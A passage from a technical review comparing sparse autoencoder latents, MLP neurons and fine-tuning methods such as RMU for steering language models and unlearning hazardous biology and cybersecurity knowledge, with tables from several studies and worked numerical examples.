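$$\bar{x}_t - \bar{x}_s = D(\bar{z}_t - \bar{z}_s) + (\bar{e}_t - \bar{e}_s).$$

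The left side is the difference-of-means direction, and the first term on the right is the latent direction. At the same layer, the two differ only by what the SAE fails to reconstruct. So the 42-point gap must come from language information in the reconstruction error, differences in strength, or the choice of layers, since SAEs were available for only some layers. It can't come from individual latents being less precise.

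The benchmark also doesn't test unrelated abilities or compare relevance when methods are equally successful at changing the language. No study described here steers with MLP neurons, labelled directions and latents, matches their effects on the target, and then checks for damage elsewhere.

Other results suggest that when a model is steered can matter as much as the direction. Hsu and colleagues steered along a single "neuron" at each layer, apparently a residual coordinate, since they edited the residual stream. This rarely worked at a fixed strength. When the strength depended on the context, both a single neuron and a random direction worked on several tasks, though generally less well than a labelled direction.

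A single MLP neuron can sometimes control a behaviour too. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) examines neurons that affect refusal, output language or the choice of arithmetic operation, and tries to predict whether steering each one can change the behaviour before the output collapses. The predictions were right for 11 of 15 new neurons, only one more than if it had always guessed the more common outcome. The paper finds such neurons by comparing activations across contrasting prompts. In one test, this method found all four controlling neurons, while gradient attribution found none. Many neuron baselines rely on this kind of attribution, so they may omit the neurons that steer best.

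## Unlearning a body of knowledge by suppressing latents

Unlearning means making a model lose a body of knowledge, such as how to engineer dangerous viruses, while keeping everything else. It is harder than changing one fact because the knowledge involves many facts and overlaps with harmless subjects such as school biology. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to do this by suppressing SAE latents in two small models. Setting a latent to zero had no effect, but pushing latents far below zero removed much of the knowledge. It also harmed unrelated exam answers more than a fine-tuning method did, though it harmed predictions of ordinary web text less. They did not test neurons.

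### Questions the models reliably answered

The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each. The older of the two models, the first-generation Gemma 2B, answered 560 of them correctly, compared with about 318 expected from guessing.

To exclude lucky guesses, Farrell and colleagues asked each question with the options in all 24 orders and kept only the questions the model got right every time. That left 172 questions for the older Gemma and 522 for Gemma 2 2B. A model that always picks the same letter is right in only 6 of the 24 orders, so it can't pass this filter.

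The filter is strict. If the older Gemma could answer some questions and picked answers to the rest at random, a score of 560 would imply that it could answer about 320 without guessing, nearly twice as many as passed. The experiment therefore measures only the loss of the model's most secure knowledge.

The filter doesn't exclude questions that a model can answer by a shortcut, though. The longest option is the right one in 42% of the biology questions, and the older Gemma tends to choose "All of the above" wherever it appears. On 39 of its 172 questions, that model picked the right option in every ordering of the options without seeing the question. A model could lose its knowledge of biology and still get these questions right, or get them wrong because an edit disrupted the shortcut.

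### Choosing latents and clamping them

The selection rule uses only how often each latent fires. Farrell and colleagues measured firing frequency on a forget set of biology texts from WMDP and a retain set of Wikipedia articles. They discarded every latent that fired on more than a set share of the retain tokens, such as 1%, then took the remaining latents that fired most often on the forget set.

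For example, a latent that fires on 5% of forget tokens and 0.5% of retain tokens passes, while one that fires on 20% and 2% fails, even though both fire ten times as often on the biology texts as on the retain texts. The rule limits how often the edit acts on ordinary text, but not how much damage it does each time.

Whenever a chosen latent fired, the researchers clamped it to a fixed negative value. They also tried multiplying its activation by a negative number, which unlearned about as much but had more side effects, especially when applied to several latents, possibly because it changes some activations by very large amounts. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on one token and 10 on another. Clamping it to −20 changes the activations by 21 and 30, while multiplying by −4 changes them by 5 and 50. The average change is similar, but the average squared change, which determines the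 side effects in the simple geometric model, is nearly twice as large for multiplication.

### One latent and one question

Farrell and colleagues began with a single latent in layer 9 of the older Gemma, which has 18 layers. The latent fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its highest activation was 10.9 on WMDP text and 2.6 on web text. It was also active on one question about antibiotic resistance, and the table shows what happened to the model's answer.

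| Latent clamped to | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: the right option keeps a probability above 99% |
| −5 | Very little |
| −10 to −15 | Probability moves from the right option to one wrong option |
| −18 to −20 | The wrong option has a probability above 99% |
| Below −20 | No further change |

The side effects were small over the useful range. Accuracy on unrelated exam questions did not fall until the clamp went beyond −30. Loss on web text barely rose until the clamp passed −20. After that, the increase in loss grew by several orders of magnitude but was still low in absolute terms.

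Setting the latent to zero doesn't change the answer, so the model can answer the question without it. The clamp to −20 must therefore have worked by moving the activation to a place where the model chooses another option, not by removing something the model needed. Karvonen and colleagues make the related point that, in tests of this kind, steering a few latents can change behaviour even when the concept is spread across many others.

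The model's confidence also suggests that it had not simply forgotten the answer, since a model without the knowledge should be unsure and this one became almost certain of a wrong option. Farrell and colleagues distinguish destroying knowledge from replacing it with something false, and leave open which is easier or more desirable. The clamp made the model wrong in 19 of the 24 orders for this question. For other latents and questions, the number ranged from 2 to 24.

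The choice of latent mattered. Clamping randomly chosen latents that were also active on the question either had no effect on the answer or changed it only with large side effects.

### Ten or more latents against fine-tuning

One latent affects only some of the questions, so Farrell and colleagues suppressed 10, 20 or 50 latents at once in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the weights of three layers. For a forget text $x_f$ and a retain text $x_r$, RMU minimises

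$$\lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is an activation in the model being trained, $h_0$ is the same activation in the original model, and $u$ is a fixed random direction. The term with $c$ trains the model to produce the same large, meaningless vector on all hazardous biology text. The term with $\alpha$ trains it to leave its activations on other text as they were.

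The comparison is well designed in one respect, because the researchers ran both methods at many strengths and plotted the damage against the amount unlearned. They measured damage by accuracy on questions about US history, geography, computer science and human aging, and by the increase in loss on 50,000 tokens of web text. They again kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders, which left 300 for Gemma 2 2B.

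Suppressing latents and RMU could unlearn about the same amount. At similar levels of unlearning, suppressing latents reduced accuracy on unrelated exam questions more than RMU did, but increased loss on web text less. Suppressing 10 latents increased that loss less than suppressing 20 or 50, while the number of latents had no clear effect on accuracy on the unrelated questions.

Farrell and colleagues cite work by Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai, who found that projecting out a single direction from an RMU model's activations restores much of the lost knowledge. Arditi and Chughtai suggested that RMU works partly by detecting hazardous text and then adding a vector large enough to overwhelm the rest of the activations. Clamping latents also disrupts activations when it detects hazardous text, much as RMU may do, but uses the SAE's encoder as the detector. RMU trains its detector for this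 purpose and penalises it for acting on retain text, while the SAE's encoder was trained only to reconstruct activations. That could explain why RMU preserves more of the exam answers.

### Why the two measures of damage disagree

Farrell and colleagues don't explain why suppressing latents looked worse than fine-tuning on exams but better on web text. The gate is probably the main reason. A latent edit has no effect on most ordinary tokens and a large effect on a few, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights and so affects every token slightly. Small effects on every token add up in the average loss, but a single large effect anywhere in an exam question can flip the answer.

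Suppose ten latents each fire on 0.1% of ordinary tokens, never on the same ones, so that suppressing them affects 1% of tokens. If this adds 0.5 to the loss on each affected token, the average loss rises by only 0.005. But a 100-token question has a 63% chance of containing at least one affected token ($1 - 0.99^{100}$), and attention can carry the disturbance to the token where the model answers. If a tenth of the questions containing an affected token change from right to wrong, accuracy falls by about 6 points.

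| Invented edit | Tokens changed | Extra loss on each | Average extra loss | Exam answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp ten latents | 1% | 0.5 | 0.005 | 6% |
| Fine-tune the weights | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 | Almost none |

The filter keeps only the answers that the model gives in all 24 orders. A small change rarely flips such an answer, so the fine-tuned model loses almost none of them, and the exam measure is insensitive to small, widespread damage.

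The latents may also fire more often on exam questions than on web text, since exam questions are closer to academic writing and questions about human aging are close to biology. Some latents seem to be tied to the multiple-choice format itself. In another experiment on the older Gemma, Farrell and colleagues chose latents by attribution, then discarded any that caused too many wrong answers to unrelated questions. They found that 3% to 5% of latents greatly increased the loss but contributed almost nothing to unlearning, so a few badly chosen latents could cause much of the damage.

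I think the exam result is more worrying for most purposes. People who use a model for geography will notice wrong answers, and a low average loss on web text won't help them.

### SAEBench's version of the test

Karvonen and colleagues turned this experiment into a standard test for SAEs. They try 16 settings for each SAE, combining 10 or 20 latents, a clamp of −25, −50, −100 or −200, and a limit of 0.1% or 1% on how often a latent may fire on the retain set. They also require at least 99% accuracy on the unrelated subjects, which is strict because it would allow only about three wrong answers on 300 exam questions, the number used in the original experiment on Gemma 2 2B.

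SAEs from late layers (layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B) scored close to zero with dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents, meaning that no setting removed much knowledge within that limit. SAEs from earlier layers did best. By the later layers, the model may have already moved the relevant information from the words of the question to the last token, so clamping latents on those words comes too late. Karvonen and colleagues describe this effect in a spelling task.

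Standard ReLU SAEs did about as well as newer types on unlearning, though they did worse on most of the other tests. So the improvements that help newer SAEs reconstruct activations or separate concepts don't seem to have made them much better for unlearning.

The scores cover only hazardous biology, because Gemma 2 2B had learned too little about the subjects of other unlearning benchmarks. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) adds results on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. In Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, suppressing the latents of a standard SAE made the answers targeted for unlearning less likely but substantially reduced the models' general usefulness. The paper attributes this loss to the latents also representing structure that the forget set shares with other text. RMU was again a strong baseline.

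### Does the direction matter?

RMU pushes activations towards a random direction, so the directions of the chosen latents may not matter either. Perhaps the encoder detects biology, and any large push then ruins the answer.

Farrell and colleagues tested whether the decoder directions of the chosen latents matter. Whenever a chosen latent fired, they clamped a randomly selected latent to a large negative value instead. In Gemma 2 2B, this unlearned much less and added more loss on web text, so the original directions mattered. In the older Gemma, the random directions unlearned just as well as the originals.

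The results for the older Gemma suggest that the SAE was useful there mainly as a detector. If so, a linear probe trained to recognise hazardous biology might have done the same job. But the two experiments differed in more than the model. One used layer 3 and a public SAE, with latents chosen by how often they fired. The other used layer 9 and an SAE the researchers trained themselves, with latents chosen by attribution. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

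### Random directions in a diffusion language model

In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Seo and Kim (2026) ran a larger comparison with random directions, but without the gate. Their model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, starts from masked text and fills it in over many steps instead of writing one token after another. They tried to remove the knowledge that WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions test, and measured side effects on all 14,042 MMLU questions.

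In each of three layers, they chose the 64 latents whose average squared activation most exceeded its value on retain text. They then fine-tuned the model to shrink the part of its activations along these latents' decoder directions, rather than clamping the latents, and added loss terms to preserve other abilities. For comparison, they did the same with 64 directions drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and with the decoder directions of 64 random latents.

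The table gives accuracy in percent. Chance is 25%.

| Directions suppressed | Strength | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.0 | 64.6 |
| Chosen latents | 0.05 | 34.2 | 62.7 |
| Gaussian | 0.1 | 35.4 | 62.7 |
| Chosen latents | 0.1 | 33.8 | 62.1 |
| Gaussian | 0.2 | 32.4 | 62.2 |
| Random latents | 0.2 | 30.2 | 61.7 |
| Chosen latents | 0.2 | 26.8 | 60.3 |
| Gaussian | 0.4 | 25.9 | 58.2 |
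| Chosen latents | 0.4 | 25.4 | 54.1 |

At a strength of 0.2, the chosen directions lowered cybersecurity accuracy by 16 points and the Gaussian ones by 11, so about two thirds of the effect didn't depend on choosing the right latents. The chosen directions also hurt performance on MMLU more, and they lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions to 61.0% and 40.4%, compared with 63.9% and 46.1% for the Gaussian directions.

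The comparison looks different when both edits lower MMLU equally. With MMLU at 62.7%, the chosen directions removed 1.2 points more of the cybersecurity knowledge, which could be chance. With MMLU at about 62.1%, the Gaussian directions removed 1.4 points more. At the highest strength, both edits reduced the model to guessing about cybersecurity, and the Gaussian edit scored 4 points higher on MMLU. Seo and Kim conclude that the chosen directions do affect behaviour but do not reliably improve the trade-off between forgetting and retaining.

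One later run gave a more favorable result for the latents. With a newly trained SAE in a single layer, the chosen directions lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 40.2%, compared with 42.6% for Gaussian directions, while MMLU accuracy was 63.7% with both. But this was a single training run that the researchers chose after seeing earlier results, and the model gave fewer valid answers with the chosen directions (72%) than with the Gaussian ones (88%).

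The missing gate may explain much of this. Suppose a latent's encoder and decoder both point along $u$, and the activation is $u$ on forget text and $-2u$ on retain text. The latent fires at 1 on the forget text and doesn't fire on the retain text, so it looks perfectly specific. But the squared component along $u$ is 1 on the forget text and 4 on the retain text, so training the model to shrink that component disturbs the retain text more. Seo and Kim found this pattern in their model at the early and middle stages of filling in the text. The chosen latents were more active on forget text, but the activations had larger components along the latents' directions on retain text.

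They also tried choosing separate latents for the early, middle and late stages. The best latents changed from stage to stage, but matching the edit to the stage had no clear benefit. Deliberately assigning the latents to the wrong stages gave similar results.

Their most useful finding for other unlearning studies is that a low multiple-choice score can come from general damage to the model as well as from lost knowledge. At a strength of 0.2, the models returned an empty answer to about 90% of cybersecurity prompts with either kind of direction. The multiple-choice test did not show this because it only compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. Those four letters together typically had a probability of 98% in the original model and 0.2% after suppression of the chosen directions. On 24 of 100 questions, the model gave the right letter the highest probability of the four but wrote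 nothing when asked to answer.

Seo and Kim also ran RMU, but with their settings it left cybersecurity accuracy almost unchanged, at 43.1%. So their study can't show how suppressing latents compares with well-tuned RMU.

### Losing French output but not French

An edit that doesn't harm a model's other abilities may still remove less knowledge than it seems to. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that ablating one French-specific latent in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's French output but left its understanding of French and its MMLU performance intact.

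Whether this edit is specific depends on its purpose. It has a large effect and apparently few side effects if the goal is to stop the model from answering in French, but it largely fails to remove the model's knowledge of French, and a test of the model's output alone would have missed that failure. The paper concludes that edits of this kind change what a model tends to output but not its knowledge, and suggests that neuron edits and even fine-tuning might be similarly shallow.

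Ablation was enough here, but it had no effect on the antibiotic resistance question. Perhaps one latent captures most of the signal that the model uses to choose its output language, while a biology answer draws on many pieces of knowledge, any of which may be enough to identify the right option.

The difference between not stating a fact and not knowing it matters for hazardous knowledge, because a model that no longer states a dangerous fact might still use it to check somebody's plan or correct a mistake. The knowledge also remains in the weights after a latent edit, as Farrell and colleagues point out, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the clamp. They suggest that the method could still be useful where people can reach the model only through a company's servers. RMU changes the weights, but Arditi and Chughtai showed that its unlearning can also be partly undone.

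### The missing comparison with neurons

No study of hazardous knowledge appears to have tested MLP neurons and SAE latents under the same protocol, so the results in this section provide little evidence about which of the two has fewer side effects. Even if RMU beats latents on exam questions, neurons could do worse than both, as expected from superposition. Neurons could also do as well as latents, as they did when Li and Subramani disabled whole tasks.

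Chen and colleagues come closest with their erasure of private facts, but they used the latents only to choose which MLP weights to delete. Their facts were also probably easier to isolate, because an invented person's phone number has few connections to other knowledge, while virology is closely connected to the rest of biology.

*SIMU* (2025) scores MLP neurons much as Dai and colleagues did, then uses the highest-scoring ones to choose which parts of the MLP to fine-tune, without switching any neurons off.

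Later work on latents has mostly tried to improve the edit. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) uses a classifier to decide which inputs to edit, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) changes the clamping, and *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) uses latents to guide changes to the weights. Hatua and colleagues study dictionary size. Even a better latent edit would still have to be compared with a neuron edit.

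Such a comparison would need a new selection rule. In Gemma and similar models, an MLP neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so Farrell and colleagues' rule would count nearly every neuron as firing on nearly every retain token and discard it. A researcher could instead rank neurons and latents by how well their activations separate forget text from retain text, and edit each one only when its activation passes a threshold.

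Building on the random-direction control, the researcher could run a more informative version that uses the same detector of hazardous text for every edit and changes only the direction of the push, using the output vectors of MLP neurons, the decoder directions of latents, or random directions. If the latents then did less damage than the neurons for the same amount of unlearning, their directions would explain the difference. If all three did equally well, as random and chosen directions did in the older Gemma, the advantage of latents would come from detecting when to intervene.

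## Why latent edits cause damage and what reduces it

Suppressing a latent can damage unrelated abilities for several reasons. The latent may also fire on text that the edit should leave alone, or its direction may represent more than the concept it is labelled with. It may have little influence on the target behaviour, so researchers have to edit it more strongly. Even a well-chosen latent does harm if the edit is applied to the wrong inputs. Researchers have tried to fix all of these problems, and some of their fixes would also work on neurons.

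### Latents that the forget and retain sets share

If the same latents fire on the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep, suppressing them disturbs both. A larger dictionary could help by giving each kind of knowledge its own latents. Hatua and colleagues tested this on four models they had fine-tuned on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. They trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 latents on every layer of each model. To make the models forget one author but remember the rest, they suppressed the 50 to 500 latents whose average activation was highest on that author's text relative to the other authors' text.

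To measure sharing, they compared the set $F$ of latents that fire on the forget text with the set $R$ that fire on the retain text:

$$J = \frac{|F \cap R|}{|F \cup R|}.$$

If the two sets have 100 latents each and share 80, the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. The table shows how selectivity and overlap changed between the smallest and largest dictionaries. "Top latents" are the 2,048 that most favor the target author.

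| Model | Selectivity | Overlap, top latents | Overlap, all active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 → 2.03 | 0.885 → 0.995 | 0.960 → 0.964 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 → 3.48 | 0.972 → 0.455 | 0.902 → 0.805 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 → 5.52 | 0.899 → 0.468 | 0.902 → 0.801 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 → 6.06 | 0.909 → 0.739 | 0.944 → 0.331 |

Larger SAE dictionaries clearly helped in the two largest models and slightly hurt in the smallest. Hatua and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary can separate two kinds of knowledge only if the model represents them separately. The choice of layer also made a large difference, but the best layers followed no pattern across models.

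The overlap figures fit this explanation only loosely. The top 2,048 latents are half of the smallest dictionary but 3% of the largest, so they would probably overlap less in a larger dictionary anyway. Among all active latents, overlap fell by about the same amount in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, yet selectivity rose far more in GPT-2 Large. Most of that rise came between 8,000 and 16,000 latents, where selectivity went from 1.10 to 4.32 while overlap fell only from 0.891 to 0.871.

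Hatua and colleagues did not separate reconstruction error from the effect of the edit, so the error may explain the jump. In GPT-2 Large, the two smallest dictionaries scored close to 1, which would happen if poor reconstruction raised the loss about equally on both sets.

Training the SAE to separate concepts attacks the problem more directly. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, did this for a model that generates images from text. Their method, SAEParate, adds a second term to the SAE's loss. Let $u_i$ be the latent activations for image $i$, scaled to length one. For two images $i$ and $j$ of the same concept, the added term is

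$$-\log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u_j / \tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(u_i \cdot u_k / \tau)},$$

where the sum runs over the other images in the batch and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar images from dissimilar ones. The term is small when images of the same concept activate similar latents and images of other concepts activate different ones. SAEParate also gives the encoder an extra nonlinear layer.

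The hardest test was to remove one combination, such as cartoon-style dogs, while keeping dogs in other styles and cartoons of other subjects. SAeUron, the earlier method that Kim and colleagues built on, trains its SAE only to reconstruct activations. The scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Measure | SAeUron | SAEParate |
|---|---|---|
| Target combination removed | 63.0 | 94.1 |
| Images sharing the target's style kept | 17.0 | 93.5 |
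| Images sharing the target's object kept | 75.8 | 91.7 |
| Unrelated images kept | 71.9 | 98.8 |

SAEParate removed more of the target than SAeUron and did less damage, so a weaker edit can't explain the difference. Kim and colleagues also kept SAeUron's procedure for choosing and suppressing latents, which makes the result good evidence that better latents can reduce side effects.

The results for removing whole objects were more mixed. In a smaller test, SAEParate raised the share of objects removed from 58% to 96%, but the share of styles kept fell from 97% to 93%. Most of the increase in removal came from the new loss term, which alone raised it to 84%. The extra encoder layer alone lowered it to 48%.

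SAEParate's drawback is that it needs labels, which SAEs normally don't need. It may not need them for every concept, because an SAE trained on half of the styles also improved removal of styles it was not trained on. Kim and colleagues tested only image models.

### Latents that split or absorb a concept

A larger dictionary also tends to divide concepts more finely, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that an SAE for Gemma 2 2B had one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Ablating only one of them would remove half of the concept, but a researcher who notices the split can edit both.

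Absorption, as with the latent for India that also encoded Asia, is harder to notice. Another SAE for the same model has a latent that appears to detect words starting with "s". It fires on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction overlaps only slightly with the "starts with S" direction (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's). But it fires about five times as strongly as the first latent, so it contributes about as much information about the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent's direction, ablating the latent no longer had much effect on the model's spelling.

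The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular unit directions $f_S$ and $f_{\text{short}}$, and the word "short" has the activation $f_S + f_{\text{short}}$. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction needs two activations of 1 to reconstruct it, for a penalty of 2. If the "short" latent points along $(f_S + f_{\text{short}})/\sqrt{2}$, it can produce the same vector alone with an activation of about 1.41, so the penalty is smaller.

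Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy setting with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature could occur only with another, it merged the two in the way just described.

Absorption can make an edit both incomplete and imprecise. Ablating the "starts with S" latent would not remove the information that "short" starts with S, and ablating the "short" latent to remove the word's meaning would also remove information about its spelling. Similarly, a latent for dangerous pathogens might stay inactive on anthrax if anthrax had its own latent, and a researcher who looked only at the texts where the pathogen latent fires most strongly would miss this.

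Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. A larger dictionary may therefore reduce the number of latents shared between forget and retain text but increase absorption. Making the SAE less sparse doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the first-letter latents missed many words in very sparse SAEs but fired on too many wrong words in less sparse ones. None of these latents did as well as a linear probe. The measured absorption rates are probably too low, because Chanin and colleagues counted only cases where one latent clearly took over from the main one.

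Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, and editing related latents together can help with splitting. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents whose directions closely match a probe's tend to steer about equally well. Adding them to the latents that score highest on a statistical test could therefore improve an edit, but each added latent could also cause side effects.

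### Latents that detect a concept without controlling it

Researchers usually choose latents that are more active when the target concept is present. This shows what a latent responds to, but not what editing it does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly reflect the words in the prompt, from output features, which affect what the model writes. One latent in Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary". Strengthening it moderately did nothing useful, and a large increase made the model repeat "school". Another latent promotes the word "hair", though it doesn't fire mainly on that word. Strengthening it moderately made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

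To find output features, Arad and colleagues use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most promotes. They strengthen the latent while the model continues "In my experience," and look up the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens. If that token has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and probability $p$, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p.$$

The output score is how much $P$ increases when the latent is strengthened. High scores were common only in later layers, and few latents responded to the same words they promoted.

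Dropping latents with low output scores roughly doubled steering success in Arad and colleagues' first test, but that test defined success as producing the same 20 tokens that the output score is based on. The *AxBench* test is more independent. The table shows *AxBench* scores, out of 2, at two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as *AxBench* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
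| Latents, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filtered latents scored about three times as high as the latents in *AxBench*, but the filter accounts for only part of that difference. Arad and colleagues' unfiltered latents already scored higher than those in *AxBench*, perhaps because of differences in how they steered. Filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose latents failed the test, and filtering doesn't help a researcher who needs one of those concepts.

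*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a more general reason to distrust selecting latents by their activations. Suppose two numbers inside a model are equal on every ordinary prompt, but the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first number will predict the output perfectly, but changing that number alone will not affect the output. Ordinary prompts can't reveal which of the two numbers the output depends on.

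Guo and colleagues use attribution, a method Li and Subramani also used, to estimate an edit's effect from the gradient. If the edit adds $\Delta$ to the activation and $F$ is the model's score for the correct answer, the estimate is the average of $\Delta \cdot \nabla F$ over prompts.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that ranked first on an activation-based score barely changed that probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, though this edit was a quarter the size of the first. The gradient closely predicted both results.

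Across four pairs of models and SAEs, the gradient correctly predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the answer's score in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe scored far below chance partly because it reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for many latents that fire only on earlier tokens. Guo and colleagues count those predictions as wrong. Their better test used up to ten latents per task, chosen on some prompts and ablated on others. For every task and model, ablating latents chosen by attribution had a larger effect than ablating those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights.

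These studies mainly measure the effect on the target. A latent with more influence on the target should need a smaller edit, and smaller edits usually do less damage, but Guo and colleagues did not test unrelated abilities. The gradient also predicts effects reliably only for moderate edits. When they steered at five times a latent's highest observed activation, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents. The clamps of −25 to −200 in *SAEBench* may well be that large.

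The effect of a latent can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* describes ablating the same latent in up to 64 contexts and recording how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If $v_i$ is the change in context $i$, scaled to length one, the consistency of the latent's effects over $n$ contexts is their average cosine similarity:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k.$$

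A value near 1 means ablation has much the same effect everywhere. Of 10,632 latents that a RAVEL mask selected for editing a city's country, only 25 had effects in one consistent direction. Between 14% and 36% of these latents, depending on the type of SAE, had effects that varied within a few dimensions, and most of the others had no clear pattern. Latents for copying and rule-following were even less regular, and three of the 239 had effects in one consistent direction.

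A latent's effect should sometimes vary between prompts. For example, a latent that helps the model copy a word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. But because of this variation, ablating a latent can look safe on a few test prompts and have a different effect on others. The study did not include neurons or labelled directions, whose effects may vary just as much.

### Edits that act on the wrong text

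The clamping method of Farrell and colleagues acts whenever a chosen latent fires, even on a single token of a history question. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* adds a check on the whole input, called a dynamic guardrail. For an input $x$, it computes

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which any chosen latent fires}}{\text{number of tokens}}.$$

The method edits the model only when $\rho$ exceeds a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of $\rho$ on Wikipedia text. It then clamps every chosen latent on every token, including tokens where the latent was inactive.

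This addresses the problem in the earlier example, where edits to 1% of tokens affected 63% of 100-token exam questions. With a threshold of 5%, the edit would act only on questions where the latent fires on at least six tokens. If the firings were independent, that would be about one question in 2,000. Firings tend to cluster in real text, so the true share would be higher.

The table compares the guardrail with earlier methods on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. The multiple-choice questions are those the original model answered correctly regardless of the order of the options. Each method uses the setting that removed the most biology knowledge while preserving at least 99% of correct answers to unrelated questions. MT-Bench tests general conversation and is scored out of 10.

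| Method | Hazardous biology (%) | Unrelated subjects (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 7.36 |
| Clamp whenever a latent fires | 59.2 | 99.0 | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 | 7.21 |
| Dynamic guardrail | 29.6 | 99.3 | 7.78 |

The guardrail and ordinary clamping had nearly equal side effects, but the guardrail brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, while ordinary clamping left more than half of the answers intact. This is one of the largest improvements in any study of latent edits, and it reverses the earlier finding that editing latents works less well than RMU.

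The cause of the improvement is harder to identify because the method also changes how latents are chosen. It ranks them by their average squared activation on forget text relative to retain text, whereas Farrell and colleagues used only how often each latent fired. The paper justifies squared activation as a measure of a latent's influence by assuming that the latent affects the output in the same way in every context. That assumption looks doubtful because researchers rarely found consistent effects, though the ranking may still work well in practice.

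The unrelated subjects were the same as in *SAEBench*, so a guardrail that reacted to all biology could still pass. The guardrail kept every answer in history, computer science and geography but 97.6% of those on human aging, the subject closest to biology, which is a small sign that it reacted to biology in general.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* compares dangerous biology with harmless biology, instead of with Wikipedia, to choose both the latents that trigger clamping and the latents to clamp. This should help the edit spare ordinary biology, but it also complicates the comparison with RMU, which the researchers trained with Wikipedia text as the retain set. The paper acknowledges that its choice of latents probably inflates the method's scores slightly on subjects such as human aging. Training RMU to preserve harmless biology would have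 shown whether the difference in results came from the latents or from the better retain set.

### Edits that change the weights

*CRISP* (2025) describes a way to make a latent edit permanent, so that people who have the weights can't run the model without it. The method selects latents that are more active on target text than on retain text, then fine-tunes the model until those latents no longer fire on the target text. PISCES (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) uses SAE latents to edit the MLP weights directly, without fine-tuning.

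*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) compared such methods on 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, uranium and the Second World War. The paper found that PISCES mainly stops a model from producing answers about a concept. The model can often still pick the right answer from a list, so the main comparison leaves PISCES out.

They also introduced an edit that combines learned features with MLP neurons. They first arrange the activations of a layer's MLP neurons in a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as

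$$A \approx ZY.$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature that combines at most 1% of the layer's neurons, or about 93 in Gemma 2 2B, and $Y$ records how strongly each feature is active on each token. The method keeps the features that are much more active on the target concept's tokens and that a language model judges to be about the concept. It uses these features to choose which neurons to edit, fewer than 3% of a layer's neurons in Gemma and 5% in Llama 3.1 8B.

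The edit doesn't switch these neurons off. If $w_j$ is the vector that neuron $j$ writes to the residual stream and $f$ is the feature's direction in that stream, scaled to length one, the new vector is

$$w_j' = w_j - \delta\,(w_j \cdot f)\, f.$$

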